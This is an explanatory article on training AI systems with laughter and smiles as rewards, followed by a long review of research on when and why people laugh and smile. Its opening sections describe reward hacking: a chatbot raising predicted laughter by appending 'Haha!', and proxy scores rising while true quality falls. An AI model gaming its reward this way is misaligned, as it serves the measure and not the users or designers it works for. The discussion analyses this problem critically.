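# Laughter and Smiles as Reward Signals for AI

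## What it means to reward an AI for laughter

Affective reactions are immediate expressions that may reflect a feeling, such as a laugh, a smile, a change in tone of voice, a typed "haha", or a heart emoji. Developers can use them to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Software turns the reaction into a number, and training changes the system so that the number tends to rise. Researchers have tried this on chatbots and a program that draws sketches, among other systems.

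Suppose a user tells a chatbot that rain ruined a barbecue, the chatbot replies that at least the burgers got a shower, and the user types "haha". A training program counts the reply as a success and slightly adjusts the chatbot's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make this kind of reply more likely. One adjustment changes almost nothing, but millions can change how the chatbot talks to everybody. The program counts the reply as a success whether the user found the joke funny or typed "haha" to be polite or to close the subject.

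### Reward signals, reward models and proxies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that scores a system's outputs and shifts the system towards those with higher scores. The score is called a reward signal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a reward as a single number for how desirable an action or state is. In the simplest design for laughter, a reply earns 1 if the user laughs and 0 if not. This score leaves out everything else about the laugh, including the reason for it.

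Training involves far more replies than people could read, so developers usually build a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would react. Its prediction serves as the reward signal. For laughter, developers would label each reply in past conversations by whether a laugh followed, then train the reward model to estimate the probability that a laugh will follow a new reply. The reward model would then score the chatbot's candidate replies without a person having to react to them.

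Most such methods also hold the chatbot near its starting point. Write x for the user's message, y for the reply and R(x, y) for the reward model's score. Training then seeks to maximise, on average over the chatbot's replies,

R(x, y) − β · log [ p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ]

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the reply before and after training, and β sets the price of change. A reply that was once very improbable must earn a higher score before training will make it common. The penalty slows every kind of change, though, and carries no information about whether a joke is any good.

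The target is what designers want, and the proxy is the measurable thing they use in its place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the target value of a reply minus its proxy value. A gap that is the same for every reply does no harm, since training depends on which replies score higher than others. The harm comes when proxy and target rank replies differently. Suppose a friendly, feeble pun draws a "haha" from 30 users in 100, and a much better dry joke draws one from only 20, because most of its readers smile at the screen and type their next question. A designer who wants funnier replies would choose the dry joke, but training on laughs favours the pun.

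Reward hacking means raising the reward signal in ways that do not serve the target. Wang and colleagues trace it to compression. A scoring system gives the same score to many different behaviours, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. A polite laugh and a helpless one both count as 1, and the polite one is probably easier to get. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) reports a cruder example, in which simply adding "Haha!" to a chatbot's reply raised the laughter predicted by a language model simulating an audience.

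Early progress can hide the problem, because a proxy and its target often improve together at first. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the proxy score kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger "gold-standard" reward model rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rising laugh count is therefore weak evidence that the jokes are still improving.

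### Explicit and implicit feedback

Ratings, votes and choices between two replies are explicit feedback because the person sets out to judge. Implicit feedback comes from behaviour with some other purpose, or none. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice as implicit when people produce them naturally, without intending to communicate explicitly. One of its examples is scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner.

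The line between implicit and explicit signals is not always clear. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on heart reactions, which they called implicit signals. But users had to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart, which is close to giving an explicit rating. A typed "haha" falls somewhere between the heart and a scowl, because the user chooses to write it but addresses it to the chatbot, not to whoever trains it.

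A trainer must interpret a laugh because, unlike a rating, it doesn't answer a known question. *WildReward* (2026) shows how much interpretation a reaction can require. Its instructions for grading users' follow-up messages use a numbered scale. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, and a message counts as positive engagement only if it combines clear positive emotion with a meaningful extension of the topic. When a message is unclear, the grader may raise or lower the score based on the quality of the chatbot's answer, so the score partly reflects the grader's opinion as well as the user's reaction.

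The absence of laughter is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples, and that some replies invite a reaction more than others. Users often copy a satisfying factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply from an open-ended chat, however much they liked it. Similarly, a missing "haha" may mean that the joke failed or that the user was in a hurry, and a good reply to someone in mourning will seldom draw a laugh.

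Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from the feedback in users' follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using this feedback to improve models helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and more complex ones. In response, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the usual evaluation is flawed. They asked models to revise flawed answers from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when shown the user's feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. AI judges comparing the revisions often preferred the version that still had the problem. The scoring of those real conversations is not very reliable, since human annotators agreed with it only weakly.

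Even at face value, the result gives little support for using laughter as a reward, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback and kept the complaints and corrections. Unlike a correction such as "You forgot the second step", "Haha" contains no instruction for doing better, and it doesn't show whether the wording, the timing or the mood of the conversation prompted the laugh.

### Training for everyone, adapting to one person

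A reaction can change a system at several levels. A speaker from Hume AI, which builds models of emotional expression, described two of them on thoughtbot's podcast *Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots*. A digital assistant that detects a user's frustration can change its next response to that user. Developers can also use the frustration to update the neural network that produced the response, which may change how the assistant responds to people who were never frustrated. Personalisation falls between these two levels, because the system keeps what it has learned about one user and applies it only to that user.

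Feedback that is right for one user can be wrong as a general rule. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, which doesn't mean that everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan recipe. When they had a model judge whether real feedback should apply to every future user with the same question, only 47.9% of it was judged to apply. Nobody has shown that the share is the same for laughter, but taste in jokes varies at least as much as diet, so one person's enjoyment of puns is a poor reason to train an AI to tell them to everyone.

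People also differ in how readily they laugh or smile, so pooled data give extra weight to the expressive ones. One remedy is to measure each reaction against the person's own average. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning via social awareness* with the faces of people looking at computer-generated sketches. Cui and colleagues expected a single way of reading reactions to be useful across people, but to work better when fitted to each person.

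### Laughter, amusement and what lies beyond them

We need separate names for several things that people conflate in ordinary speech. Laughter is a vocal and bodily act, while a smile is a facial expression. Amusement is the feeling of finding something funny. Funniness is the property of a joke or remark that causes amusement or, on another view, merits it. Enjoyment is liking an experience while it lasts, whether or not anything in it is funny. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going over a longer period.

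Someone reading a comic novel on a train may be amused but silent, while a patient waiting for test results may laugh without being amused. *Relaxed vigilance* (Nelson, 2026), a paper on humour in healthcare teams, holds that humour and laughter can each occur without the other, and uses an imagined meeting to show how laughter works at a tense moment. Clinicians are reviewing an error that nearly harmed a patient, and the room has gone quiet. One of them remarks that at least they are still talking to each other, and several people laugh. The remark is hardly a joke, but Nelson suggests that the laugh releases tension and lets the discussion go on.

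People often smile or laugh without doing both, since most smiles are silent and a person can laugh on the phone without smiling. Smiles don't always show amusement either. Cui and colleagues note that a smile may also mean satisfaction, encouragement or frustration. In the sketch experiment, Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own faces in the webcam window, and one participant smiled broadly at a scribble.

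Amusement is an uncertain guide to funniness. A good joke no longer amuses someone hearing it for the tenth time, though the joke is the same, and an overtired person may laugh helplessly at an ordinary word like "spoon". Funniness also doesn't guarantee enjoyment, since a clever insult at a wedding can be funny while nobody at the table enjoys hearing it. Enjoyment can also conflict with wellbeing, as when a chatbot keeps a student entertained until three in the morning before an exam.

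A laugh is a proxy for different targets depending on what the designer is building. For a joke-writing tool, the target is funniness, and readers who are amused but don't laugh are a large source of error. For a companion chatbot, the target may be wellbeing, and even a perfect measure of amusement would miss most of that.

### The case for affective rewards

The first argument for using laughter and smiles as rewards is that they are plentiful. People react anyway, so, as Jaques and colleagues put it, training can draw on human judgement without additional human effort. Ratings are scarcer: *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which included "ha" and "lol" among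 its chatbots' rewards, found that users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, even when told to vote.

Some kinds of reaction are much more common than others, however. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart. Faces provide a continuous stream of reactions, but only from people who agree to leave a camera on.

Passively collected behaviour can also provide evidence of preference that the text lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and gaze while people compared chatbot answers. A reward model working from the text alone predicted which answer a person preferred 55% of the time, barely above chance, and adding the recordings raised this to 64%. The researchers expect future assistants to use facial expressions as well. However, their result doesn't show that laughter would improve predictions, because lingering over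 a paragraph is different from laughing at it.

A second argument is that people can recognise some things they cannot define. Lambert describes learning from human feedback as a method for goals that are hard to specify, because people often cannot put their preferences into words. Humour fits this description well, since no one can write rules for a good joke that are detailed enough to score one automatically, yet listeners respond within a second or so. Jaques and colleagues make the same argument about drawing, and compare their system to an artist who adjusts her work after watching how critics react.

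Others add that reactions come from the people who use the product. Conventional training relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these annotators' priorities can differ from users'. They call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Alan Cowen, Hume AI's chief executive, goes further in remarks published in CDO Magazine's *Hume AI Launches “Emotionally Intelligent” Chatbot EVI* (2024), where he dismisses ratings as superficial and error-prone and proposes that AI learn directly from "proxies of human happiness". Hume AI's podcast series *The Feelings Lab* (2022) presents laughs and sighs as a way to optimise AI for wellbeing, though Cowen also mentions using self-reports and objective indicators there.

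Jaques and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is about safety: an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction will be less likely to act against human interests. They imagine a home assistant that treats an angry tone as a penalty and stops doing whatever provoked it. That seems plausible when the assistant botches a command, because annoyance soon follows the mistake. The argument is much weaker when people are pleased by something that is bad for them, or laugh for reasons that have little to do with what the system did.

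Research finds that people laugh far more in company than alone, and mostly after remarks that are not jokes. If the same holds when the company is a machine, a chatbot can get more laughs either by being funnier or by becoming a companion people laugh easily with. Both would increase its reward, so it is unclear what a system rewarded for laughter would learn.

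## When people laugh, and at what

The claim that people mostly laugh at remarks that are not jokes comes largely from fieldwork by Robert Provine, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. He first showed people episodes of *Saturday Night Live* and a routine by the comedian George Carlin in a laboratory, but they didn't laugh much. According to Edge's *Science Times Findings* (2007), he then observed people on city pavements and in suburban malls.

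### Overheard laughter

In *Laughter Punctuates Speech* (1993), Provine analysed 1,200 episodes of laughter among young adults in public places. Tian, Mazzocconi and Ginzburg quote his procedure in *When do we laugh?* (2016). When observers heard a laugh, they wrote down the comment just before it, who had laughed, and the gender and estimated age of the speaker and the audience. The comment counted as part of the episode only if it came within about a second of the laugh. The episode ended when someone spoke or a second passed without laughter. Observers estimated these times on the spot.

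Provine's team judged only about 10–20% of the laughter episodes to be humorous. Typical lines before a laugh were "I know" and "I'll see you guys later", and even the wittier ones were rarely funnier than "You smell like you had a good workout". Speakers laughed 46% more than their audiences on average, a figure cited in *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children* (Addyman, Fogelquist and colleagues, 2018). The difference was larger for women, and audiences of both sexes laughed more when the speaker was a man. Over 99% of the laughs came in pauses at the ends of phrases or sentences, and Provine concluded that speech takes priority over laughter in the use of the voice.

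Provine's 10–20% figure doesn't measure how likely a joke is to get a laugh, because the observers wrote down only remarks that led to one. In a conversation of 1,000 remarks, for example, 20 might be jokes. If half the jokes and 5% of the other remarks got a laugh, there would be 10 laughs after jokes and 49 after other remarks. Jokes would then account for only 17% of the laughs, even though a joke was ten times as likely to get one. A reward for laughter would depend on how likely each kind of reply is to get a laugh, so the figure doesn't by itself show that such a reward would fail to encourage jokes.

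### A week of laughter diaries

Four years earlier, Provine and Fischer had asked students to keep a diary for a week and note every time they laughed, smiled or talked. Addyman and colleagues report that laughter was over 30 times more likely in company than alone, and smiling over six times. In *Robert Provine* (2022), a review of his work, Scott, Cai and Billing note that the students also laughed less just before going to sleep and less still just after waking.

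Students may not be typical, since many live among friends of their own age. The method also relies on people noticing their laughs and remembering to write them down. Someone who laughs briefly at a memory on the bus may forget it by evening, but a laugh with a friend is part of an event worth recording, so the diaries may exaggerate how much more people laugh in company. Company also brings conversation, teasing and jokes, and a diary can't show whether other people make laughter easier or provide more to laugh at.

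The 30-fold figure comes from the students' records of a week of ordinary life, but later writers have applied it to other situations. *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding* (Dunbar, 2022) says that people are up to 30 times more likely to laugh at a comedy video in a group than at the same video alone. The experiment by Addyman and colleagues, which did show people the same videos, found a ratio of about eight.

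Researchers who watched people in public also found that smiling depends on company. In studies that Addyman and colleagues review, bowlers were more likely to smile when interacting with others than when scoring a strike. Olympic gold medallists smiled most when facing the people presenting their medals and only occasionally during the rest of the ceremony, although they were presumably happy throughout.

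### The same cartoons, alone and in company

Addyman and colleagues showed 20 children the same three *Bernard Bear* videos, which are slapstick without dialogue, and varied how many children watched together. The children were aged two and a half to four and attended a preschool in Twickenham, west London. Over six weeks, each child watched one video alone, one with another child and one in a group of six or eight. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of three orders, so every video had solitary, paired and group viewers. After each video, a researcher privately asked the child to rate how funny it was by choosing a happy, neutral or sad face.

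On average a child laughed 0.9 times when alone, 7.6 times with one companion and 8.2 times in a group. The figures for smiles were 4.1, 11.4 and 11.9. One companion made about as much difference as five or seven, although the researchers had expected children in larger groups to laugh more. They found no association between group size and how funny the children said the videos were.

The eightfold ratio is only approximate, because more than half the children never laughed when alone and one child produced over half of all the solitary laughs. It is much more certain that company increased laughter. Company raised smiling less than laughing, as it had in the diaries, so a camera that counts smiles may detect less of this effect than a microphone that counts laughs.

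This evidence is stronger than the field counts. The children watched the same videos in every condition, whereas people chatting in a mall differ from people alone in what they are doing and hearing, as well as in their company. The researchers compared each child's behaviour across conditions, so naturally giggly children could not distort the result by being only in the groups. They also included children who didn't laugh in the average, while Provine's observers had no record of people who didn't laugh.

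The ratings are weaker evidence than the laugh counts. Three cartoon faces are a crude scale, and three-year-olds may not use it consistently, so the children could have found the videos funnier in company without their choices showing it. The children could also catch laughter from each other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of company from contagion. Earlier experiments reviewed by Addyman and colleagues partly separate the two. In one, seven- and eight-year-olds listened to funny recordings through headphones. They laughed and smiled more beside a companion who wasn't listening than they did alone, and more still when the companion heard the recording too. In another, adults watched a video in four situations, ranging from alone to sitting with a friend. One group believed a friend was watching the same video in another room. Smiling, which the researchers measured from electrical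 activity in the cheek muscles, increased as the situation became more social, but it was not associated with how much emotion people said they felt.

People can't copy the smile of a friend in another room, so the belief that someone is sharing the experience seems to matter in itself. These experiments didn't test whether people think of a chatbot as sharing a joke with them.

### The social uses of a laugh

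Scott and colleagues, drawing on Provine, write that people use laughter in conversation to show or seek affiliation, affection, agreement, understanding and recognition. Mazzocconi, Tian and Ginzburg looked for such uses in recorded conversations in French and Mandarin Chinese (*Multi-layered analysis of laughter*, 2016). The most common use was showing enjoyment, followed by smoothing over an awkward moment, showing agreement, marking one's own remark as funny, and winning the other person's goodwill.

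Mazzocconi and colleagues describe a role-play in which a traveller at a border turns out to be the officer's parent-in-law. The traveller laughs and suggests that getting the visa will be easy. The officer laughs too, says that they have to follow the rules, and laughs again while explaining that there are some questions to ask. The researchers classify the officer's second laugh as smoothing, because it softens the refusal of a favour. In another conversation, two people are planning a shared flat, and one proposes cooking a very good pasta. The other laughs to show agreement and says "yes! why not?"

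Some social uses of laughter are unfriendly, and Mazzocconi and colleagues put laughs that damage a conversation, such as mockery, in a separate class. They also criticise earlier classifications, including one with eight social functions and another with only three types of laugh, for confusing what causes a laugh with what it does. Joy, for example, is a cause and affiliation is an effect, but the same laugh can involve both, as when someone laughs politely at a colleague's story and also finds it funny.

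Dunbar proposes that laughter's oldest function is bonding. Monkeys and apes bond by grooming each other, which releases endorphins, the brain's own opiates. But grooming is slow and usually involves only two animals at a time, and no primate species spends more than about 18.5% of the day on it. Primate species that live in larger groups groom more, and Dunbar calculates from this trend that people in groups of about 150 would have to groom for 41% of their waking hours. In seven societies for which he has figures, people spent about 20% of the day on social interaction of any kind. Laughter could have made up the difference, since several people can laugh together without touching. Dunbar argues that laughing together still releases endorphins and makes people feel closer.

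*In sync through laughter?* (Schäfer, Hoehl and Pletti, 2026) tested whether laughter brings strangers closer. In Vienna, 98 pairs of young adults played a word game and watched animal videos. Some pairs got absurd words and clumsy animals, with recorded laughter. Others got neutral words and videos, with sounds such as wind and water. In each group, some pairs did the tasks together, while a wooden panel and headphones separated the others. All the pairs then talked freely for ten minutes. Afterwards they rated how much they liked each other and how close they felt, and answered questions about spending money on the other person and helping them move house. The researchers also measured brain activity with sensors on the scalp, because they suspected that laughter brings people closer by synchronizing their brain activity.

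The researchers found no sign of this. Real partners' brain activity was no better aligned than that of participants paired at random afterwards. The funny material made pairs laugh more while they played and watched, but it didn't make them like each other more. Its estimated effect on liking was −0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 8 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.26). The estimated effect on closeness was also near zero.

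Schäfer and colleagues got a different answer when they considered how long each pair had actually laughed. They compared statistical models with and without this measure. The comparison strongly favoured including it to predict liking, closeness and willingness to spend money on the other person, but not to predict willingness to help them move.

The two answers are not equally well supported. The researchers assigned the funny material at random, so a difference between the groups would have been good evidence that laughter causes liking. They did not control how much participants laughed, and people who like each other probably laugh more as a result. How much participants liked each other before interacting strongly predicted how much they liked each other at the end.

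The evidence for the amount of laughter is also problematic. In the main models, its estimated effect on liking, closeness, money and help was zero, with an interval of roughly −0.59 to 0.59 for each, even though these outcomes have different scales. Such uniform intervals suggest that the estimates mostly reflect the models' built-in assumptions rather than the data, which is hard to reconcile with strong evidence for including the variable. Other models linked laughter during the free conversation to liking and closeness, but they did not adjust for first impressions.

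The experiment doesn't refute Dunbar's hypothesis, which is mainly about involuntary laughter. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that much of the laughter between the strangers was polite. Pairs in all four conditions also laughed for about 50 seconds during the conversation, so the funny material had no lasting effect on how much they laughed. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that an extra minute or two of laughter will make two strangers like each other more.

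### What the overheard remarks left out

Tian and colleagues dispute the inference that laughter after a plain remark has nothing to do with humour. They argue that an overheard remark may not be what the laugh is about, and that even when it is, the humour may depend on something other than the words. In one of their examples, two people are designing an imaginary flat that already has two bathrooms. One says "I want another bathroom" and the other laughs. An observer who heard only that sentence would record it as a plain remark. In another example, two people ask each other how they are and laugh because they have just started acting out a scene.

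To test Provine's assumption, Tian and colleagues examined 657 laughs from two French-speaking and two Chinese-speaking pairs and marked what each laugh seemed to be about (the "laughable"). Only about 30% of the laughs came immediately after the laughable. Others began before or during it, or up to several seconds later, when the conversation had moved on. Provine also found that people wait for the end of a phrase to laugh, but in this study more than half of the laughs without speech began while the other person was talking. Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Provine left out laughs mixed with the laugher's own words, which made up 36% of the French laughs and 47% of the Chinese ones.

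A training program that credits every laugh to the chatbot's last reply relies on Provine's assumption that people laugh at whatever was said just before. It may reward that reply when the user is still amused by something from three messages ago or is laughing at their own remark, as the speakers in Provine's study often seemed to do.

Mazzocconi and colleagues, working with the same recordings, classified about 85% of the laughs in both languages as responses to incongruity, meaning something that clashes with expectations. The remaining laughs expressed closeness to the other person. The 85% figure doesn't contradict Provine's 10–20%, because incongruity covers more than humour. Mazzocconi and colleagues explain even a laugh that smooths over an awkward moment as a response to a clash of expectations. Tian and colleagues don't say what share of the incongruities were funny.

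The 85% figure is also uncertain. When a second person classified a tenth of the French material, agreement was especially poor on incongruity, because one of the two coders almost never judged it absent. The tasks also invited joking. The pairs designed the flat, acted out the border interview, and invented a film scene in which something embarrassing happens. They laughed 56 times per ten minutes in French and 26 times in Chinese, compared with about six in an earlier study of conversation.

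Mazzocconi and colleagues later extended the work to more speakers and to British English. Their newer scheme separates social incongruities (roughly, breaches of social expectations) from pragmatic ones (roughly, gaps between what someone says and what they mean). According to Bryant and Bainbridge's review *Laughter and culture* (2022), the proportions were similar across the three languages, though the samples were small. Neither a laugh's intensity nor its timing relative to the laughable predicted what the laugh was for.

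For *Why Do We Laugh?* (2025), Inoue, Elmers and colleagues had five people read 900 casual Japanese text chats and judge, line by line, whether the other person would laugh next. A majority expected a laugh after 3,739 lines (14.8%), but all five did after only 163. The researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write reasons for the majority's judgements and sort them into ten categories, which could overlap. It assigned "Humor and Surprise" to 86.5% of the cases, "Empathy and Affinity" to 80.6% and "Relaxed Atmosphere" to 79.0%. At least two-thirds of the cases therefore had both the humour and empathy labels.

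In one of these chats, a woman assures her friend that it is fine to tell her husband everything, then adds that her own husband doesn't seem to listen to her: "Huh, that's strange." A reader can easily see both a small joke and a shared complaint in this. But the percentages describe a model's guesses about why readers thought somebody would laugh, not reports from the people chatting. GPT-4o was also unreliable at finding these moments, missing more than half when asked to do so without help.

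### How company and humour combine

All this makes it difficult to say what share of laughter is social, and the experiment in Vienna suggests that the question has no single answer. Schäfer and colleagues timed how long at least one member of each pair was laughing during the games and videos. The averages, in seconds, were:

| | Together | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Funny material | 135.0 | 51.2 |
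| Neutral material | 36.1 | 0.5 |

With neutral material, company raised laughter from half a second to 36 seconds, and some of this was presumably a response to what the partners said to each other. With funny material, company raised laughter less than threefold. How much more people laugh in company therefore depends heavily on what they are doing, so a general figure like "30 times" is of little use. The recorded laughter that came with the funny material probably raised both figures in the top row.

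If the effects of humour and company simply added up, pairs who shared the funny material would have laughed for about 87 seconds. They laughed for 135, so humour increased laughter more when people were together than when they were alone. Because the two effects interact, those 135 seconds can't be divided into a social part and a humorous part.

It is fair to call laughter "mostly social" if that means people are much more likely to laugh in company, even at the same material. The recordings also support a second meaning, that people often use laughs to influence a conversation. The phrase should not be taken to mean that most laughs occur without amusement. Scott and colleagues write that "most of the laughter we produce has nothing to do with humour", but Provine's observers judged remarks out of context and could not measure what anyone felt. Laughter can still be related to funniness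 when company influences it. In the headphone experiment, company clearly affected how much children laughed and smiled, yet the children who laughed and smiled most also rated the recordings funniest.

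## Polite and spontaneous laughs and smiles

Designers who want to use laughs to measure funniness could try to exclude polite ones. A polite laugh serves a social purpose, whether people produce it deliberately or by habit, while a spontaneous laugh happens with little or no voluntary control. This works only if the two differ detectably in audio or video, and if spontaneous laughs depend less than polite ones on whether other people are present.

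### Two systems of vocal control

Neuroscientists generally propose that two systems produce laughter. *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter* (Kamiloğlu, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) links spontaneous laughs to an ancient system along the brain's midline that also produces innate calls. These laughs require little movement of the tongue and lips. Deliberate laughs depend on areas towards the sides of the motor cortex that also control learned sounds such as speech. This system lets people imitate a laugh, much as they can imitate a sneeze.

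Research on recognising voices fits this account. People identify a speaker better from a deliberate laugh than from a spontaneous one, perhaps because a deliberate laugh carries more of that person's habits of speech. Doctors have also seen patients with Parkinson's disease laugh when an implanted electrode stimulates the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations*, a review that describes these cases, notes that brain scans have provided little direct evidence about how people produce laughs.

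Writers differ on how separate the systems are. Fike (2026), in *Your Brain Has Two Different Laughs*, a news report on a review in *Trends in Neurosciences*, calls them "entirely separate". *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter* describes the pathways as only partly separable, and Scott and colleagues think that much natural laughter probably involves both. Partial separation seems the safer claim, because the evidence from healthy people is thin. According to the review, as Fike reports it, spontaneous laughter is nearly impossible to trigger reliably in a laboratory.

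### How well listeners tell them apart

Physical arousal tightens the vocal folds and raises the air pressure below them. Spontaneous laughs therefore tend to be higher in pitch and noisier than polite ones, with shorter bursts and more breathy gaps between the voiced parts. In *'Should we laugh?'*, Krepsz, Horváth and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier experiments, most of which found that spontaneous laughs last longer. The experiments agree less about pitch and contradict each other on several other measures.

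In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies* (2018), Bryant, Fessler and colleagues played 36 laughs by American women to 884 people around the world. Half the laughs came from conversations between friends. The other half came from women whom a researcher had told "now laugh". Listeners judged whether each laugh was real or fake and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% between societies and was above chance in all of them.

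A statistical model that used only the sound did better, at 77%, though the plausible range is 64–86% because there were so few laughs. The model and the listeners relied on partly different features. Breathy gaps best distinguished the two groups of laughs, but high pitch and uneven loudness did more to convince listeners that a laugh was real. People could therefore be more likely than the model to mistake an excited fake laugh for a real one.

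Listeners may do better in ordinary life, because Bryant and colleagues matched the laughs for length and evened out their volume, which removed two possible cues. In another way, their test was easier than the task a designer faces. A woman who laughs because a researcher tells her to isn't being polite, and nobody checked that the friends were laughing from amusement, though friends also laugh out of politeness.

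Kamiloğlu and colleagues came closer to the relevant comparison by recording Dutch and Japanese speakers laughing at funny videos of their own choice and laughing politely at jokes that weren't funny. But from almost 800 recordings, the researchers chose the 16 that listeners had found easiest to sort and most authentic, so their main experiment doesn't show how well people can tell ordinary examples apart.

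### Why everyday laughs are hard to sort

Krepsz and colleagues took 49 unstaged laughs by 27 Hungarian women from three-way conversations about subjects such as weddings and job hunting, and 170 people judged whether each laugh was voluntary or involuntary. For 55% of the laughs, fewer than two-thirds of the listeners agreed on an answer. At least 80% agreed on only one laugh in ten. The listeners had no "don't know" option, so some of the disagreement probably came from guessing.

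Among the laughs that most listeners agreed on, those they called "involuntary" lasted 924 milliseconds on average, compared with 520 for the "voluntary" ones. The "involuntary" laughs also had a pitch range of about an octave, three times that of the "voluntary" ones. Nobody knew which laughs really were involuntary, so the measurements only describe what Hungarian listeners think an involuntary laugh sounds like.

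Mixed laughs are one likely reason for the disagreement. A dinner guest who finds her host's story mildly funny may start laughing spontaneously, then deliberately laugh harder and longer. Another may start laughing politely and then lose control. Scott and colleagues compare laughter with speech, much of which is automatic and well practised but still partly under voluntary control. Habitual chuckles could be similar, as when someone chuckles at the end of a colleague's sentence without deciding to and without being amused.

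Involuntary laughter and amused laughter are therefore different categories. *Tickling induces a unique type of spontaneous laughter* covers a clear example, since someone being tickled can laugh helplessly without hearing a joke. People can also laugh deliberately at something they find funny, to show a friend that they got the joke.

### Laughing at the boss's jokes

Hu, Parke and colleagues argue in *Faking it with the boss’s jokes?* (2024) that the more often leaders joke, the more pressure followers feel to act amused, whatever the quality of the jokes. They call faking or exaggerating positive emotions "surface acting", and they expected more of it from followers who readily accept that some people have more power than others (high "power distance" values).

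Hu and colleagues found support for both ideas in a field experiment, a laboratory experiment and a field study that surveyed people several times. One of the experiments had 212 volunteers in groups of three to five, according to Free Malaysia Today's *You don’t always have to laugh at your boss’ jokes* (2024). More faking also led to more emotional exhaustion and lower job satisfaction. In *Laughing at the Boss’s Jokes* (2024), Randall S. Peterson, one of the researchers, describes the effect as a hidden strain on employees.

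These studies concern pressure to fake amusement. They don't show what share of workplace laughs are fake, or that leaders should stop joking. *Leader humor*, Hu's review of the wider research, identifies three ways leaders' humour helps followers and three ways it harms them.

The important result for a reward signal is that the number of jokes matters separately from their quality. Ten weak jokes from a boss may get more laughs than two good ones, so a program that adds up laughs over a conversation could favour whoever jokes most. A chatbot can't promote or sack its users, so they probably feel less pressure to laugh. But employees testing a chatbot in front of the manager who commissioned it have much the same reason to laugh as the people Hu's team studied.

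Status may also affect men's and women's laughter differently. *Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions* (Perkins Booker, Cohn and Zellou, 2024) cites McLachlan's suggestion that men and women laugh about equally in playful discussions, but women laugh more in serious ones, which often involve differences in status. If so, the same number of laughs could mean different things from different users.

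### Smiles in company

Smiles need separate evidence, partly because people can hold a smile for much longer than a laugh. Kraut and Johnston's *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling* (1979) reports that bowlers smiled more at their companions than at a strike. This finding comes from the first of the paper's four studies, which covered 1,793 balls.

The second study took place in a bowling alley, where bowlers see their score while facing the pins and turn towards their friends a moment later. They often smiled at their friends but rarely at the pins. If smiles simply expressed pleasure at the score, the bowlers would often have smiled before turning round.

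Emotion played a larger role in Kraut and Johnston's other studies. Ice hockey fans smiled both when talking to people and when something good happened to their team. Pedestrians smiled much more when talking, but only slightly more in pleasant weather than in bad. None of these studies concerned jokes, so they show more about how smiles relate to happiness than to amusement.

In Fridlund's *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991), people who believed a friend was watching the same video in another room smiled more than people who thought their friend was nearby but busy with questionnaires, who in turn smiled more than people watching alone. Fridlund also described the design to other people, some of them experts, and asked them to predict the results. They wrongly expected smiles to follow emotion.

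Fridlund concluded that people who smile alone may be smiling for an imagined audience. The experiment supports this for people who were given a particular friend to think about. The idea is hard to test as a general explanation of solitary smiles, because anyone who smiles alone might be imagining somebody.

Later work found that feeling also matters. Hess, Banse and Kappas, in *The Intensity of Facial Expression Is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation* (1995), varied both how funny the films were and who was present. Both affected people's expressions, and the effect of company depended on whether the other person was a friend or a stranger. Smiles, like laughs, therefore depend on both the material and the company.

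### Whether the eyes reveal enjoyment

A popular way to identify a genuine smile is to look at the eyes. In 1862 the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne argued that people can pull up the corners of the mouth at will, but that only real joy contracts the muscle around the eyes, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin. Psychologists call a smile that uses both the mouth and eye muscles a Duchenne smile. *The Duchenne Smile* (Ekman, Davidson and Friesen, 1990) supported the idea by finding that people produced more of these smiles during pleasant films than unpleasant ones, and that the smiles were related to the positive feelings they reported.

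In *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?* (2009), Krumhuber and Manstead tested whether people can also fake a smile around the eyes. They compared people who smiled at amusing material with people they told to pose a smile. Duchenne smiles were about equally common in the two groups. Other features, such as symmetry and how long the smile stayed at its peak, were more useful to observers who watched the smiles on video.

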